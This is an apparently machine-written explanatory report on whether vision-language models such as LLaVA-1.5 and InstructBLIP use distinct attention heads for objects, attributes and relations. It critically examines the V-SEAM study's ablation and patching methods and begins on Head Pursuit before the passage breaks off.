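# Do large vision-language models use separate attention heads for different kinds of meaning?

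## The claim and the parts of the model it concerns

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text, usually a question, and produces text. Most join an image encoder to a large language model. Inside the language model, units called attention heads move information from one position in the input to another. A model with 7 billion parameters has about a thousand of them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have tried to work out what individual heads do, and some claim that different heads handle different kinds of meaning.

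Suppose a photograph shows a man in a blue shirt beside a horse, with a dog at his feet. The question "Is there a dog in the picture?" is about an object, "Is the shirt blue?" is about an attribute, and "Is the man to the left of the horse?" is about a relation between two things. A model that answers all three correctly might use the same attention heads each time or different ones. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) tested two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, on yes-or-no questions of these kinds and concluded that such models develop "semantically differentiated reasoning pathways". That phrase can mean several things, some much harder to establish than others, and distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what a head does and where it is in the model.

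### How the model is put together

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced LLaVA-1.5, describes the common design of large vision-language models as a pre-trained image encoder, a pre-trained language model and a connector between them. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The encoder divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into a 24-by-24 grid of patches and produces one vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 576 patches.

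The connector then converts these vectors into the format of the language model. The first LLaVA, presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), does this with a single matrix W: H = W · Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H the converted ones. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. In both models, each patch becomes a vector of the same length as the word vectors. *Imp* (2024), which builds on the same design, explains that the 576 visual vectors and the word vectors of the question then form one sequence, which the language model processes as a whole. The items in this sequence are called tokens, so an image in LLaVA-1.5 takes up as much room as 576 tokens of text.

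InstructBLIP condenses the image first. Its connector, the Q-Former (short for Querying Transformer), comes from *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes it as an information bottleneck. It contains a fixed number of learned vectors, the queries, which collect features from the encoder's output. BLIP-2 had 32 queries of 768 numbers each, while a CLIP encoder of the size the paper cites outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so the bottleneck lets through roughly a tenth as many numbers. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) changed the Q-Former to also take in the text of the question, which steers the queries towards the features needed to answer it.

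The two designs therefore differ in where the question can begin to affect how the model sorts the contents of an image. LLaVA's encoder and connector don't receive the question. In the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, the image also comes before the question, and each position in the language model can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The internal states at LLaVA's 576 image positions are therefore the same in every layer, whether the question is about the dog, the shirt or the horse. Any sorting by category has to happen at the words of the question or after them. In InstructBLIP, some of it may already have happened in the Q-Former, and a study that counts heads only in the language model would miss it.

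LLaVA and InstructBLIP also differ in how they were trained. LLaVA's language model received further training on questions about images. Dai and colleagues kept InstructBLIP's language model frozen and trained only the Q-Former, so the language model's heads were trained on text alone. If some of them specialise in colour, they came to do so before the model received any images.

### What a head reads and writes

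*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists 32 layers with 32 heads each for the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 1,024 heads in total. At every position in the sequence, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the current vectors and adds the outputs of its heads to them, then the output of a feed-forward block (often called the MLP). The final value of the stream is therefore the sum of the starting vector and everything the heads and blocks have added. At the last position, an output matrix turns this sum into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. In the example, the answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" has the higher logit.

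A single head moves information between positions. Leaving out the rescaling that comes before each layer, its output at position i is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where x_j is the vector at position j. The attention weights A_ij are positive and sum to one, and they set how much the head takes from each position. The matrices W_V and W_O set which features of those vectors it passes on. Training fixes the matrices, but the weights depend on the input. One head can therefore draw on the dog's patches for one question and on the shirt's patches for another, and different content doesn't by itself require different heads. A head would count as a colour head in a more interesting sense if its matrices let colour through and dropped most other things.

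Many studies use attention weights to identify important heads because the weights are easy to record. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, point out that where a head attends is only correlational evidence. To show that the model uses a head, a researcher has to intervene on it.

### Four tools

Ablation removes a head's contribution and measures the effect on the answer. The later layers still need a vector in its place. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses the head's output on another, randomly chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the mean to zeros because zero has no special meaning for the network. They generally recommend a replacement from a carefully chosen second input over both, partly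 because it tends to keep the internal states closer to normal. If accuracy falls after an ablation, the intact model was relying on that head for those questions, but the drop doesn't show what the head does. Removing a head that helps to parse English can spoil the answer to the shirt question, just as removing a head for colour can. Kadir and Sonntag make this point about heads that attend to images, and they compare each set of heads with random sets that take the same number from each layer. If accuracy doesn't fall, the head may still matter, because other components sometimes make up for a missing one (self-repair).

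Activation patching replaces an internal state with one from a second run that differs in a chosen respect. Take the photograph and a copy in which an image editor has turned the shirt green. The researcher runs the model on the original with the question "Is the shirt blue?" and saves the output of one head, then runs it on the green copy with the saved output in place of the new one. If the answer moves from "no" towards "yes", that output carried information about the shirt's colour. Wang and colleagues measure the movement as

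$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{edited}}$$

where ℓ is the logit of the answer that was right for the original photograph. Whatever the two runs have in common, such as the grammar of the question, plays no part in the difference. That is the advantage over ablation, and it's also a limit: a head that responds to blue and green shirts alike will not show up, however much the answer depends on it.

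Copying a state from the original run into the edited one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether the original state is necessary to keep the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. Restoring one head does nothing if the answer needs two heads together, and spoiling one does nothing if either head is enough. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, reads an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, which doesn't follow when two heads have to act together. A refinement called path patching lets the copied state affect only one chosen later component, whereas ordinary patching lets it affect everything downstream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes path patching as patching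 the edges of the network's computational graph. Of the techniques described here, only this one directly tests a connection between two heads.

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the state at some layer, or to the output of a single component, to get scores for words as though the network ended there. If "blue" scores near the top for a head's output, that output favours the word. *PatchLens* contrasts the logit lens, which only reads a state, with patching, which intervenes on it. Because the logit lens only reads the state, it can't show whether later layers use what it finds. It also misses information that the model holds in a form unlike its output vocabulary. For example, a state could well encode that the man's patches are to the left of the horse's even if "left" never scores near the top.

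Probing trains a small classifier to predict a property, such as the colour of the shirt, from the model's internal states. If the probe succeeds, the states contain that information in a form the classifier can extract. Wang and colleagues object that the results depend on the probe's design and that a probe can pick up spurious correlations. A simpler problem is that LLaVA's image positions hold the same states whichever question follows, so a probe that finds the shirt's colour there will find it just as well when the model is answering the question about the dog.

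### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that the heads that matter most for colour questions differ from those that matter most for relation questions. Such differences are easy to find and easy to overrate. Importance scores are noisy, so even two halves of the colour questions will give somewhat different lists of top heads. But even one shared head is more than chance predicts, since two lists of ten drawn at random from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Better evidence for the claim would be a colour list that agrees much more with a second colour list, made from fresh questions, than with a relation list of the same length. The questions should also be worded alike, because otherwise the heads may be responding to the difference between "Is there a" and "Is the" rather than to the subject matter.

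A stronger version of the claim is that removing a category's heads harms that category most. Heads that pass this test are category-specific, and heads that matter for many or all categories are general-purpose. The test requires removing the colour heads and asking the model questions from every category, then restoring them and doing the same with the relation heads. If removing the colour heads harms colour answers more than relation answers, colour questions may simply be easier to disrupt. Removing the relation heads should therefore harm relation answers more than colour answers. This pair of results is called a double dissociation. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers shows how much damage any removal of that size would do.

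The unit of measurement can also make a head look specialized. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that probabilities don't change in proportion to logits. Suppose a general-purpose head adds 2 to the logit margin of the right answer over the wrong one in every category. Removing it would lower the probability of a correct yes-or-no answer from 99 to 93 per cent in one category, but from 70 to 24 per cent in another. Measured in probabilities, the head would look specialized for the category with the lower starting probability, even though removing it lowers the logit margin by 2 in both.

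In the strongest version of the claim, "pathway" is meant literally, and information about each category travels through its own series of connected heads. For the shirt question, one head might move information from the shirt's patches to the word "shirt", and another might move it from there to the last position, where the model answers. Selective damage isn't enough to establish this, because ten colour heads could each add a little to the answer directly, without depending on one another, and removing them would still hurt colour most. Evidence for a route has to concern the links between heads. Path patching should show that the later head depends on what the earlier one wrote, and cutting that link should impair answers to colour questions without affecting those about the dog and the horse. Separate routes would probably still merge at the end, since all three questions are answered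 "yes" or "no" at the same position.

### Two rival accounts

One alternative is diffuse computation, in which many heads each contribute a little and serve many categories. Removing the ten best heads for colour would then reduce accuracy barely more than removing ten random heads from the same layers. As the researcher removed more heads, accuracy would decline gradually and at about the same rate for every category. A small effect from removing one head at a time is weaker evidence, because it would also occur if a few important heads could compensate for one another. Diffuse computation could also produce evidence for the weakest form of the claim. When hundreds of heads have nearly equal scores, chance variation in the data determines which ten rank highest, so the lists for two categories will differ.

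Under the other alternative, a few heads still contribute most, but they are the same few for every category. Such a head might fetch information from whatever region the question names, such as the dog, the shirt or the horse. The formula for a head's output allows this, since the attention weights change with the question. Evidence would favour this account if a small set of heads ranked near the top for all categories and removing them harmed performance on every category by similar amounts, well beyond the harm from removing random sets of heads.

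A model could also combine shared and specialised heads. A shared head could retrieve the features of the named region, and a few later heads could pick out colour or position from those features. Removing the shared head would then worsen performance on every category, while removing a later head would mainly affect its own category. An experiment that tested only the later heads would find the specialised heads but miss the shared one.

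## V-SEAM: heads for objects, attributes and relations

V-SEAM stands for Visual Semantic Editing and Attention Modulating, named for its two separate experiments. In the first, Wang and colleagues edit photographs and use activation patching to find the layers in which LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B process objects, attributes and relations. In the second, they ablate attention heads one at a time to find those that matter most for each kind of question. The claim about differentiated pathways rests mainly on the second experiment, which doesn't use the edited photographs. Wang and colleagues presented the work at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference, in November 2025.

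### The questions and the edited images

The questions come from GQA, a dataset of 22 million questions about photographs, with annotations that list the objects in each picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Wang and colleagues took 12,647 yes-or-no questions, about half with the answer "yes", and sorted them into seven subtypes. The object questions ask whether the picture contains an animal (1,070 questions), a vehicle (1,740) or an indoor item such as a mirror (2,092). The attribute questions are about colour (1,500) or material (1,300). The relation questions are about position (1,950), as in "Is the man right of the horse?", or actions (2,995), as in "Is the woman holding the skis?"

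To edit a picture, the researchers have the language model GPT-4o rewrite the question so that one element changes. For example, "Is the chair made of wood?" becomes "Is the chair made of metal?" The dataset's annotations or an object detector locate the chair, a segmentation model called SAM traces its outline, and an image editor called PowerPaint repaints only the area inside. The researchers checked the results by eye and discarded under 1 per cent of the rewritten questions and about 10 per cent of the edited images. It isn't clear how this works when the original answer is "no". In one of their examples, the shirt is black and the question changes from whether it's blue to whether it's black, which already matches the picture.

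They then keep a question for patching only if the model answers it correctly for the original picture and gives a different answer for the edited one. The new answer is usually correct for the edited picture, so the filter selects cases in which the model detects the edit. It drops questions that the model answers the same way whatever the picture shows, for example if it answers "yes" to any question about a wooden chair.

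Local edits disturb the picture less than the older methods of adding noise or masking a region. The researchers measured this with the cosine similarity between the image encoder's features before and after the change, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. On the colour questions, their edits scored 0.92, masking scored 0.60, and redrawing the whole picture with a diffusion model scored 0.69. The lightest noise they tried scored 0.88. Their edits for action questions scored lower, at 0.85, because changing what a person is doing requires more repainting than changing the colour of a shirt.

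### Which layers handle what

The researchers copy internal states from the original run into the edited run, layer by layer, and record how much of the original answer's logit this restores. In both models, they find that the early layers (0 to 5) mostly process the image, layers 6 to 15 combine image and text, and later layers mainly process the question. They locate image-text matching in about layers 5 to 10 for objects and 9 to 15 for attributes and relations.

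Restoring LLaVA's image positions at a given layer helps only if later positions still have to read from them, so the layer at which the effect fades shows roughly when the question's positions have finished reading from the image. Each head belongs to a single layer, so if those positions read the dog at layer 7 and the colour of the shirt at layer 12, different heads must be involved. This is indirect evidence for partial separation. It has one advantage over the head-level results, which is that the question is the same in both runs, so the question's grammar cancels out. But the two ranges of layers overlap, and both are read only approximately from averaged curves. A relation question also requires the model to find two objects before comparing them, which could push the relevant layers later even if the same kinds of heads were involved.

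At the last position, where the model answers, the attention layer with the largest effect comes before the feed-forward layer with the largest effect. These are layers 16 and 18 in LLaVA, and layers 13 and 23 in InstructBLIP. When the logit lens is applied to a question about an action, the important attention layers favour words such as "hold", "woman" and "ski", while the feed-forward blocks favour "yes" or "no". Wang and colleagues conclude that attention retrieves the relevant content and the feed-forward blocks do more to determine the answer. These results don't show whether different heads retrieve different content.

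### How the heads get their scores

Patching each of about a thousand heads at every position would take too long, so for individual heads the researchers switch to ablation. Write u_h for the output of head h before the matrix W_O converts it for the residual stream. They replace it with the mean output of the other H − 1 heads in the same layer:

$$\tilde u_h = \frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h' \neq h} u_{h'}$$

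They then record the change in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\Delta p_h = p(\text{correct} \mid u_h \text{ replaced}) - p(\text{correct} \mid \text{intact model})$$

They average this separately over the questions the intact model answers correctly and those it answers wrongly. A subtype's *positive heads* are the ten whose replacement most lowers the probability on the correctly answered questions, and its *negative heads* are the ten whose replacement most raises it on the wrongly answered ones.

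Wang and colleagues intend the replacement to remove the head's contribution while preserving the structure of the layer. The choice is unusual because it averages over heads, whereas ordinary mean ablation averages over inputs. Each head has its own coordinates, which its own part of W_O maps into the residual stream, so the fifth number in one head's output is unrelated to the fifth number in another's. The mean of 31 such vectors is therefore close to arbitrary. It is probably also small in magnitude, since unrelated values partly cancel, so the method may act much like zero ablation.

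Each subtype's list of heads also depends more on questions the model is unsure about than on easy ones, because the score measures the change in probability rather than in logits.

The switch from patching to ablation matters more, because the wording of the question cancels out in patching but not in ablation. The lists of heads can therefore reflect differences in how the questions are worded, however carefully the images were edited.

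Finally, the researchers use the scores to improve the models. They take the size c of each head's average effect and rescale it within the positive and the negative group:

$$\lambda_h = \frac{c_h - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}}$$

V-SEAM multiplies the output of each positive head by 1 + λ and that of each negative head by 1 − λ, without changing the model's parameters. Within each group, λ ranges from 0 for the weakest head to 1 for the strongest, so the strongest positive head's output doubles, the strongest negative head's output becomes zero, and the weakest heads' outputs stay the same.

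### What removing and rescaling heads does

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when Wang and colleagues remove a subtype's ten positive heads, its ten negative heads or ten random heads, and when they rescale both the positive and negative heads.

| Model | Subtype | Intact | Without positive | Without negative | Without ten random | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Colour | 76.13 | 74.40 | 79.73 | 76.00 | 80.27 |
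| LLaVA | Material | 78.84 | 75.62 | 83.77 | 78.92 | 85.31 |
| LLaVA | Animal | 96.45 | 95.33 | 97.01 | 96.36 | 97.10 |
| LLaVA | Vehicle | 90.29 | 89.20 | 92.70 | 90.11 | 92.87 |
| LLaVA | Indoor | 83.80 | 79.64 | 88.58 | 83.13 | 89.77 |
| LLaVA | Action | 88.21 | 86.44 | 92.89 | 88.08 | 93.29 |
| LLaVA | Spatial | 77.85 | 73.18 | 85.33 | 77.79 | 88.92 |
| InstructBLIP | Colour | 77.53 | 75.47 | 80.47 | 77.53 | 81.27 |
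| InstructBLIP | Material | 81.38 | 80.23 | 85.08 | 81.15 | 86.84 |
| InstructBLIP | Animal | 96.17 | 94.86 | 97.38 | 96.07 | 97.48 |
| InstructBLIP | Vehicle | 90.06 | 87.30 | 93.10 | 90.00 | 93.85 |
| InstructBLIP | Indoor | 87.14 | 80.45 | 92.78 | 87.14 | 92.83 |
| InstructBLIP | Action | 90.88 | 81.17 | 95.19 | 91.86 | 96.03 |
| InstructBLIP | Spatial | 87.64 | 71.90 | 95.59 | 86.51 | 96.77 |

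In the researchers' averages over the three levels, removing the positive heads lowers LLaVA's accuracy from 84.7 to 82.3 per cent, while removing random heads lowers it only to 84.6. InstructBLIP's accuracy falls from 87.0 to 82.3 per cent without the positive heads, while removing random heads raises it slightly, to 87.3. The averages' figures for object questions match the mean of animals and vehicles alone, so they seem to leave out indoor items, on which both models lose more accuracy.

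Most of the drops in LLaVA's accuracy are small. On animals, it answers 12 fewer questions correctly out of 1,070. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so removing LLaVA's ten colour heads eliminates roughly 7 per cent of its advantage over guessing on colour questions. The other heads supply the rest or make up for the missing ones. This is close to what would happen if the computation were spread across many heads, although removing random heads has even less effect.

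Removing InstructBLIP's relation heads, by contrast, lowers accuracy by 9.7 points on actions and 15.7 on spatial questions. The spatial drop is about 42 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing. The model evidently relies heavily on these ten heads out of 1,024, although they learned from text alone.

The random removals are a weaker control than they could be, because Wang and colleagues don't match the random heads to the layers of the positive ones or report how many random sets they drew. For InstructBLIP, random removal raises accuracy on actions by 1.0 point and lowers it on spatial questions by 1.1. Removing the ten material heads lowers accuracy by 1.2 points, which is hardly distinguishable from the effects of random removal.

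None of these results shows that the damage is selective. For each list of heads removed, the published results give accuracy only on the matching subtype. They don't include accuracy on animals without the colour heads, or on colours without the spatial heads. The 15.7-point fall could also have occurred if the ten heads served every category. The most important missing experiment is to remove one category's heads and test the other categories.

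### Were the gains real?

Rescaling raises accuracy on every subtype, with the largest gain, 11 points, for LLaVA on spatial questions. But the researchers measured the gains on the same questions they used to score the heads. Rescaling the ten heads that rank as most harmful out of 1,024 on a set of questions should improve accuracy somewhat on that set, even if the ranking is partly due to chance.

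Wang and colleagues came closest to testing on new questions when they chose and scored the heads on a random 10 to 50 per cent of the questions and then tested on all of them, ten times for each sample size. With 10 per cent, LLaVA's average rose from 83.6 to 86.3, compared with 89.1 when they used all the questions to choose and score the heads. Even if rescaling had made LLaVA answer every question in the sampled tenth correctly, that would account for only about 1.6 of the 2.7 points gained, so accuracy on the remaining questions must have risen by at least about 1.2 points. For InstructBLIP, which went from 86.6 to 88.2, the same calculation gives a minimum rise of only about 0.3 points. Some of the benefit therefore extends to new questions, but these figures are for rescaling, and the researchers ran no such test for removing the positive heads.

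V-SEAM's significance tests add little. V-SEAM drew 1,000 random samples of 100 questions each, computed the gain in each sample and ran a t-test on the gains as though they were independent observations. For attributes, the mean gain over the intact model was 7.92 points, with a standard deviation of 2.96 and a t-value of about 85. But the samples all come from the same questions, so drawing 4,000 samples could double the t-value without any new data. The mean gain is also odd, because the gain on the full set of attribute questions was 5.3 points, and the average of 1,000 random samples should have been within a few tenths of that.

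Two other datasets provide a better check. One of them, POPE, tests whether models report objects that aren't there, using three sets of about 3,000 questions on whether a named object is in the image. With heads and scores taken from GQA, LLaVA's accuracy rises from 85.8 to 86.6 per cent for common objects, from 83.5 to 84.3 for objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, and from 86.7 to 88.5 for random objects. InstructBLIP gains between 1.5 and 1.8 points. For LLaVA, the GQA heads do slightly better than heads chosen on POPE itself.

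COCO-QA has open questions with short answers, such as "What color is the car?" The same editing improves both models on all three kinds of question tested:

| COCO-QA questions | LLaVA intact | LLaVA rescaled | InstructBLIP intact | InstructBLIP rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80.48 | 82.35 | 65.54 | 68.49 |
| Object | 85.15 | 86.40 | 78.40 | 80.12 |
| Location | 61.84 | 62.98 | 67.39 | 69.01 |

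These gains are smaller than those on GQA, but they can't come from chance features of the GQA questions. They are weaker evidence for the claim about categories, because Wang and colleagues don't say which subtype's heads they used on which COCO-QA questions, and they don't test, for example, the spatial heads on the colour questions.

Much of the improvement on GQA also comes from the negative heads, which the researchers say generalise across categories. Removing these heads without changing the positive ones raises LLaVA from 84.7 to 88.5 per cent, and full rescaling raises it to 89.5. InstructBLIP rises from 87.0 to 90.9 with removal alone and to 91.7 with full rescaling. A method that found only heads that harm performance across categories would therefore have produced about four-fifths of the gain.

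### How far the lists overlap

The abstract describes positive heads as often shared within a level and different across levels. The paper gives no overall measure of this, but it lists the top ten heads for every subtype. The counts and averages below are this report's own, based on those lists. A head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer, both starting from 0, so L16H1 is head 1 in layer 16.

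Take colour and material in LLaVA, with the heads sorted by layer:

| Subtype | Ten positive heads in LLaVA |
|---|---|
| Colour | L0H11, L6H19, L7H23, L11H29, **L15H7**, **L16H1**, L16H4, **L22H11**, L24H11, L26H15 |
| Material | L3H14, L6H17, L8H15, L9H22, L12H23, L13H8, L14H18, **L15H7**, **L16H1**, **L22H11** |

The two lists share three heads, where about 0.1 would be expected by chance. Wang and colleagues present these three as LLaVA's attribute heads, but only L15H7 is absent from the lists for other levels. L16H1 is also among the ten positive heads for actions, and L22H11 is among those for indoor items.

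The next table shows the same count for every pair of subtypes, with LLaVA before the slash and InstructBLIP after it. Pairs within one level are in bold.

| | Material | Indoor | Animal | Vehicle | Action | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | **3 / 2** | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Material | | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Indoor | | | **3 / 5** | **3 / 4** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
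| Animal | | | | **6 / 4** | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Vehicle | | | | | 1 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| Action | | | | | | **2 / 7** |

In LLaVA, two subtypes share an average of 3.4 heads if they belong to the same level and 0.8 if they don't. In InstructBLIP, the averages are 4.4 and 1.4. (InstructBLIP's lists for indoor items and animals each contain L23H30 twice, so each names only nine different heads.) Separation by level is therefore visible in both models. But overlap across levels is eight times what chance would give in LLaVA and about fourteen times in InstructBLIP, so some heads matter for quite different kinds of content.

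Some levels have more distinct sets of heads than others. InstructBLIP's material list shares two heads with each of the other six subtypes, so it overlaps with colour no more than with the rest. Vehicles share four heads with spatial questions, as many as with animals or indoor items. In LLaVA, five of the eight heads that the researchers name as common to a level also appear on a positive list at another level, as do seven of the thirteen in InstructBLIP. Wang and colleagues suggest that L11H28 and L23H30 in InstructBLIP may be "universal positive heads".

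The paper doesn't compare lists made from different questions of the same subtype, so some of the difference between the colour and material lists may be noise. It also gives the ranking without the scores, so a reader can't see whether the tenth head scores clearly higher than the eleventh.

### Meaning or wording?

In this study, questions in different categories are also worded differently. Object questions have the form "Is there a dog in this picture?", while the colour and spatial questions begin with "Is the". The wording alone could therefore explain why the lists of heads differ.

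The overlaps in InstructBLIP fit this explanation. The three object subtypes use the same sentence with a different noun, and they share four or five heads. Actions and positions both use sentences with two nouns, and they share seven. The sentences for colour and material are less alike ("Is the shirt blue?", "Is the chair made of wood?"), and these subtypes share two heads. LLaVA fits less well, since its two relation lists share only two heads. Wording can't be the whole explanation, but the design can't separate its effect from that of meaning.

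LLaVA's head L0H11 illustrates the difficulty. It is in the first layer, so no earlier layer has combined the words of the question. It is a positive head for colour and all three object subtypes and a negative head for both relation subtypes. Although this pattern makes it look like the study's best candidate for a head that does something specific to objects, it could be reacting to image content, to individual words such as "there", or to both.

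The questions also differ in how much work they require. For an object question, the model must find one thing or detect its absence. For an attribute question, it must find the thing and check a property, and for a relation question, it must find two things and compare them. Different heads may therefore matter at each level because they support different operations, regardless of the subject matter.

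A researcher could reduce the problem by putting every question in the same form, such as "Does the picture show a dog?", "Does the picture show a blue shirt?" and "Does the picture show a man to the left of a horse?" If the lists still separated by level, differences in sentence form could not explain it. Using the edited images to score heads would also help.

The COCO-QA results are somewhat reassuring, since the editing still helps when the questions take a different form. They don't resolve the matter, because most of the benefit on GQA came from negative heads, and nobody has shown that the COCO-QA benefit comes from anything else.

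Wang and colleagues also offer evidence that positive heads respond to content. For animals and actions, they measured how much of each head's attention falls inside the box around the relevant object. In LLaVA, the share is 83.8 per cent for the positive animal heads and 7.1 per cent for the negative ones. For actions, it is 87.0 and 15.6 per cent. InstructBLIP has similar values, but its language model receives condensed query vectors instead of image patches, and they don't explain how they traced attention from these vectors back to regions of the picture. The contrast in LLaVA suggests that its positive heads attend to the relevant object, but so would a general-purpose head that fetches information from whichever region the question names.

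### Heads that are both positive and negative

The researchers describe positive and negative heads as "mutually exclusive" and take this as a sign that they have distinct roles. In LLaVA, no head is on both lists for the same subtype. In InstructBLIP, four of the ten positive heads for colour (L6H10, L10H7, L10H23 and L11H26) are also among the ten negative heads for colour, and one head, L11H27, is on both lists for material. Under the rescaling formula, each of these heads should be both amplified and weakened, and the researchers don't say which applies.

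This is possible because the two scores come from different questions. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit margin of whichever answer the model already favours over the alternative. On a question that the model gets right with a margin of 2, removing the head lowers the probability of the correct answer from 88 to 73 per cent, so the head looks helpful. On a question that the model gets wrong by the same margin, removing it raises the probability of the correct answer from 12 to 27 per cent, so the head looks harmful. The model's answer stays the same in both cases. The head has no connection with colour, and removing it would affect confidence more than accuracy.

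Replacing any head that affects the answer tends to make the model less certain, which lowers the probability of the correct answer where the model was right and raises it where the model was wrong. A head that scores high on both lists may therefore only have a large effect in general.

This can't explain LLaVA's most persistent negative heads, L29H11, L30H11 and L31H11, which are on the negative lists of all seven subtypes and on no positive list, but a bias towards "no" might. On POPE's questions about common objects, the intact LLaVA misses about 23 of every 100 objects that are present and reports about 5 that aren't, based on its recall and F1 score. After rescaling, it misses about 20 and wrongly reports about 6. InstructBLIP goes from 27 misses to about 20, while its false reports rise from about 5 to 8 or more. Both models say "yes" more often, whether or not the object is present.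 If the negative heads push towards "no" regardless of the picture, it would make sense for them to be on all seven negative lists, because every question in the study has a yes-or-no answer. The gains on the open questions in COCO-QA must have some other source.

The numbering of these heads is strange. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary in this kind of model, so heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection. Yet 12 of the 83 different heads in LLaVA's positive and negative lists are number 11, where one would expect two or three. In InstructBLIP, 7 of 63 are number 30, where one would expect two. This could be coincidence. It could also happen if the code replaced a fixed slice of the layer's combined output, after W_O, instead of the output of one head. All layers write to the same residual stream, so a slice that tends to hold large values would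 then stand out in layer after layer, and the lists would not identify heads. Wang and colleagues have released their code and data, so someone could check.

### The authors' own reservations

Wang and colleagues list three limitations. They only studied simple yes-or-no questions, which leaves out counting, sorting and multi-step reasoning. Patching requires many runs of the model, so the method would take a lot of computation on larger models. They also don't know whether the heads they found cooperate or compete, or whether the model routes information differently for different domains.

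This last reservation applies to the word "pathways", because the study removes heads one at a time or in groups of ten and does not test connections between them. A head's absence from a list is also weak evidence that it plays no part, since other heads may compensate for its removal.

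## Head Pursuit: heads that write colours, numbers and sentiments

V-SEAM selects heads by how much removing them harms the model's performance, which doesn't show what those heads contribute. The opposite approach first examines what each head writes into the model's running state, selects the heads whose output resembles colour words or number words, and then intervenes on them. This approach was first used on image encoders.

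### Heads with a theme in image encoders

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studied CLIP, whose image encoder LLaVA-1.5 uses. CLIP places pictures and captions in one space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the caption "a dog". The vector for a picture is a sum of contributions from patches, layers and heads, so a researcher can look for descriptions that match one head's contribution. The paper's procedure, TextSpan, starts from a pool of descriptions and picks the one that accounts for the largest share of what the head writes. It then removes that description's direction from the head's output before picking the next, so that each description accounts for something new.

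Many heads had a theme, such as location or shape. Gandelsman and colleagues' list for one head includes "Image with a pair of subjects", "Image with five subjects" and "Image with a trio of friends". Other lists have themes that are harder to name, such as one that includes a preschool teacher, Samoa and the letter K. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models, used ChatGPT to name the themes, and found lower "entanglement" scores in the two largest models (0.34 and 0.36) than in the four smaller ones (0.44 to 0.54). *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extended the approach to other image encoders by mapping their components' contributions into CLIP's space.

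He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, looked at where encoder heads attend instead of what they write. For each head, they add up the attention that every patch receives and work out how often a patch of the foreground object gets more than a patch of the background. This proportion, the AUROC, is 1 for a head that always favours the object and 0 for one that always favours the background. Both count as specialised, so the score is

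$$\text{SHS}_h = \max(\text{AUROC}_h,\ 1 - \text{AUROC}_h)$$

The score runs from 0.5 to 1. It averages about 0.63 in 11 encoders with full attention, where every patch can attend to every other, and 0.585 in five that mostly confine attention to small windows. The two groups don't overlap, but four of the five encoders in the second group come from different sizes of one model, Qwen2.5-VL, and share the same design. An average of 0.63 is mild specialisation, since it means a patch on the favoured side wins only 63 comparisons in 100.

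He and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages, in an encoder they had trained themselves. Removing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered the mean result on 23 benchmarks by 1.25 points, and removing the eight with the lowest scores lowered it by 1.07. They seem to have ranked the heads by raw AUROC, without counting a strong preference in either direction as a high score, so the second group may contain heads that specialise in the background rather than unspecialised heads. Either way, the degree or direction of a head's preference didn't predict how much the model relied on it. Removing all 16 heads together lowered the score by 16.7 points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, but didn't lower it on MMMU, which depends more on reasoning. He and colleagues conclude that the specialisation is a collective property of the heads.

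Since LLaVA's encoder doesn't receive the question, any heads that respond to what someone asks about a picture must be in the language model.

### How Head Pursuit scores a head

A language model's own text directions are the token vectors in its output matrix, which the logit lens also uses. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses these vectors as a dictionary to describe each head.

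They first record what a head adds to the residual stream on n inputs and stack the results in a matrix H with n rows. For pictures, each row is the head's average output over the image positions. The aim is to approximate H with a small number of dictionary vectors. The algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, comes from signal processing and chooses words one at a time. If R is the part of H that the chosen words don't yet explain, the next word is the one whose vector D_j best matches R over all inputs together:

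$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| D_j \cdot R_i \right|$$

The algorithm then refits the weights of all the words chosen so far by least squares, subtracts the new approximation from H to update R, and repeats. Basile and colleagues typically run it for 50 rounds.

To score heads for colour, they restrict the dictionary to colour words. A head's score is the share of the variance in its output that these words explain. If H_r is the final approximation, and leaving aside whether one first subtracts the mean, this is

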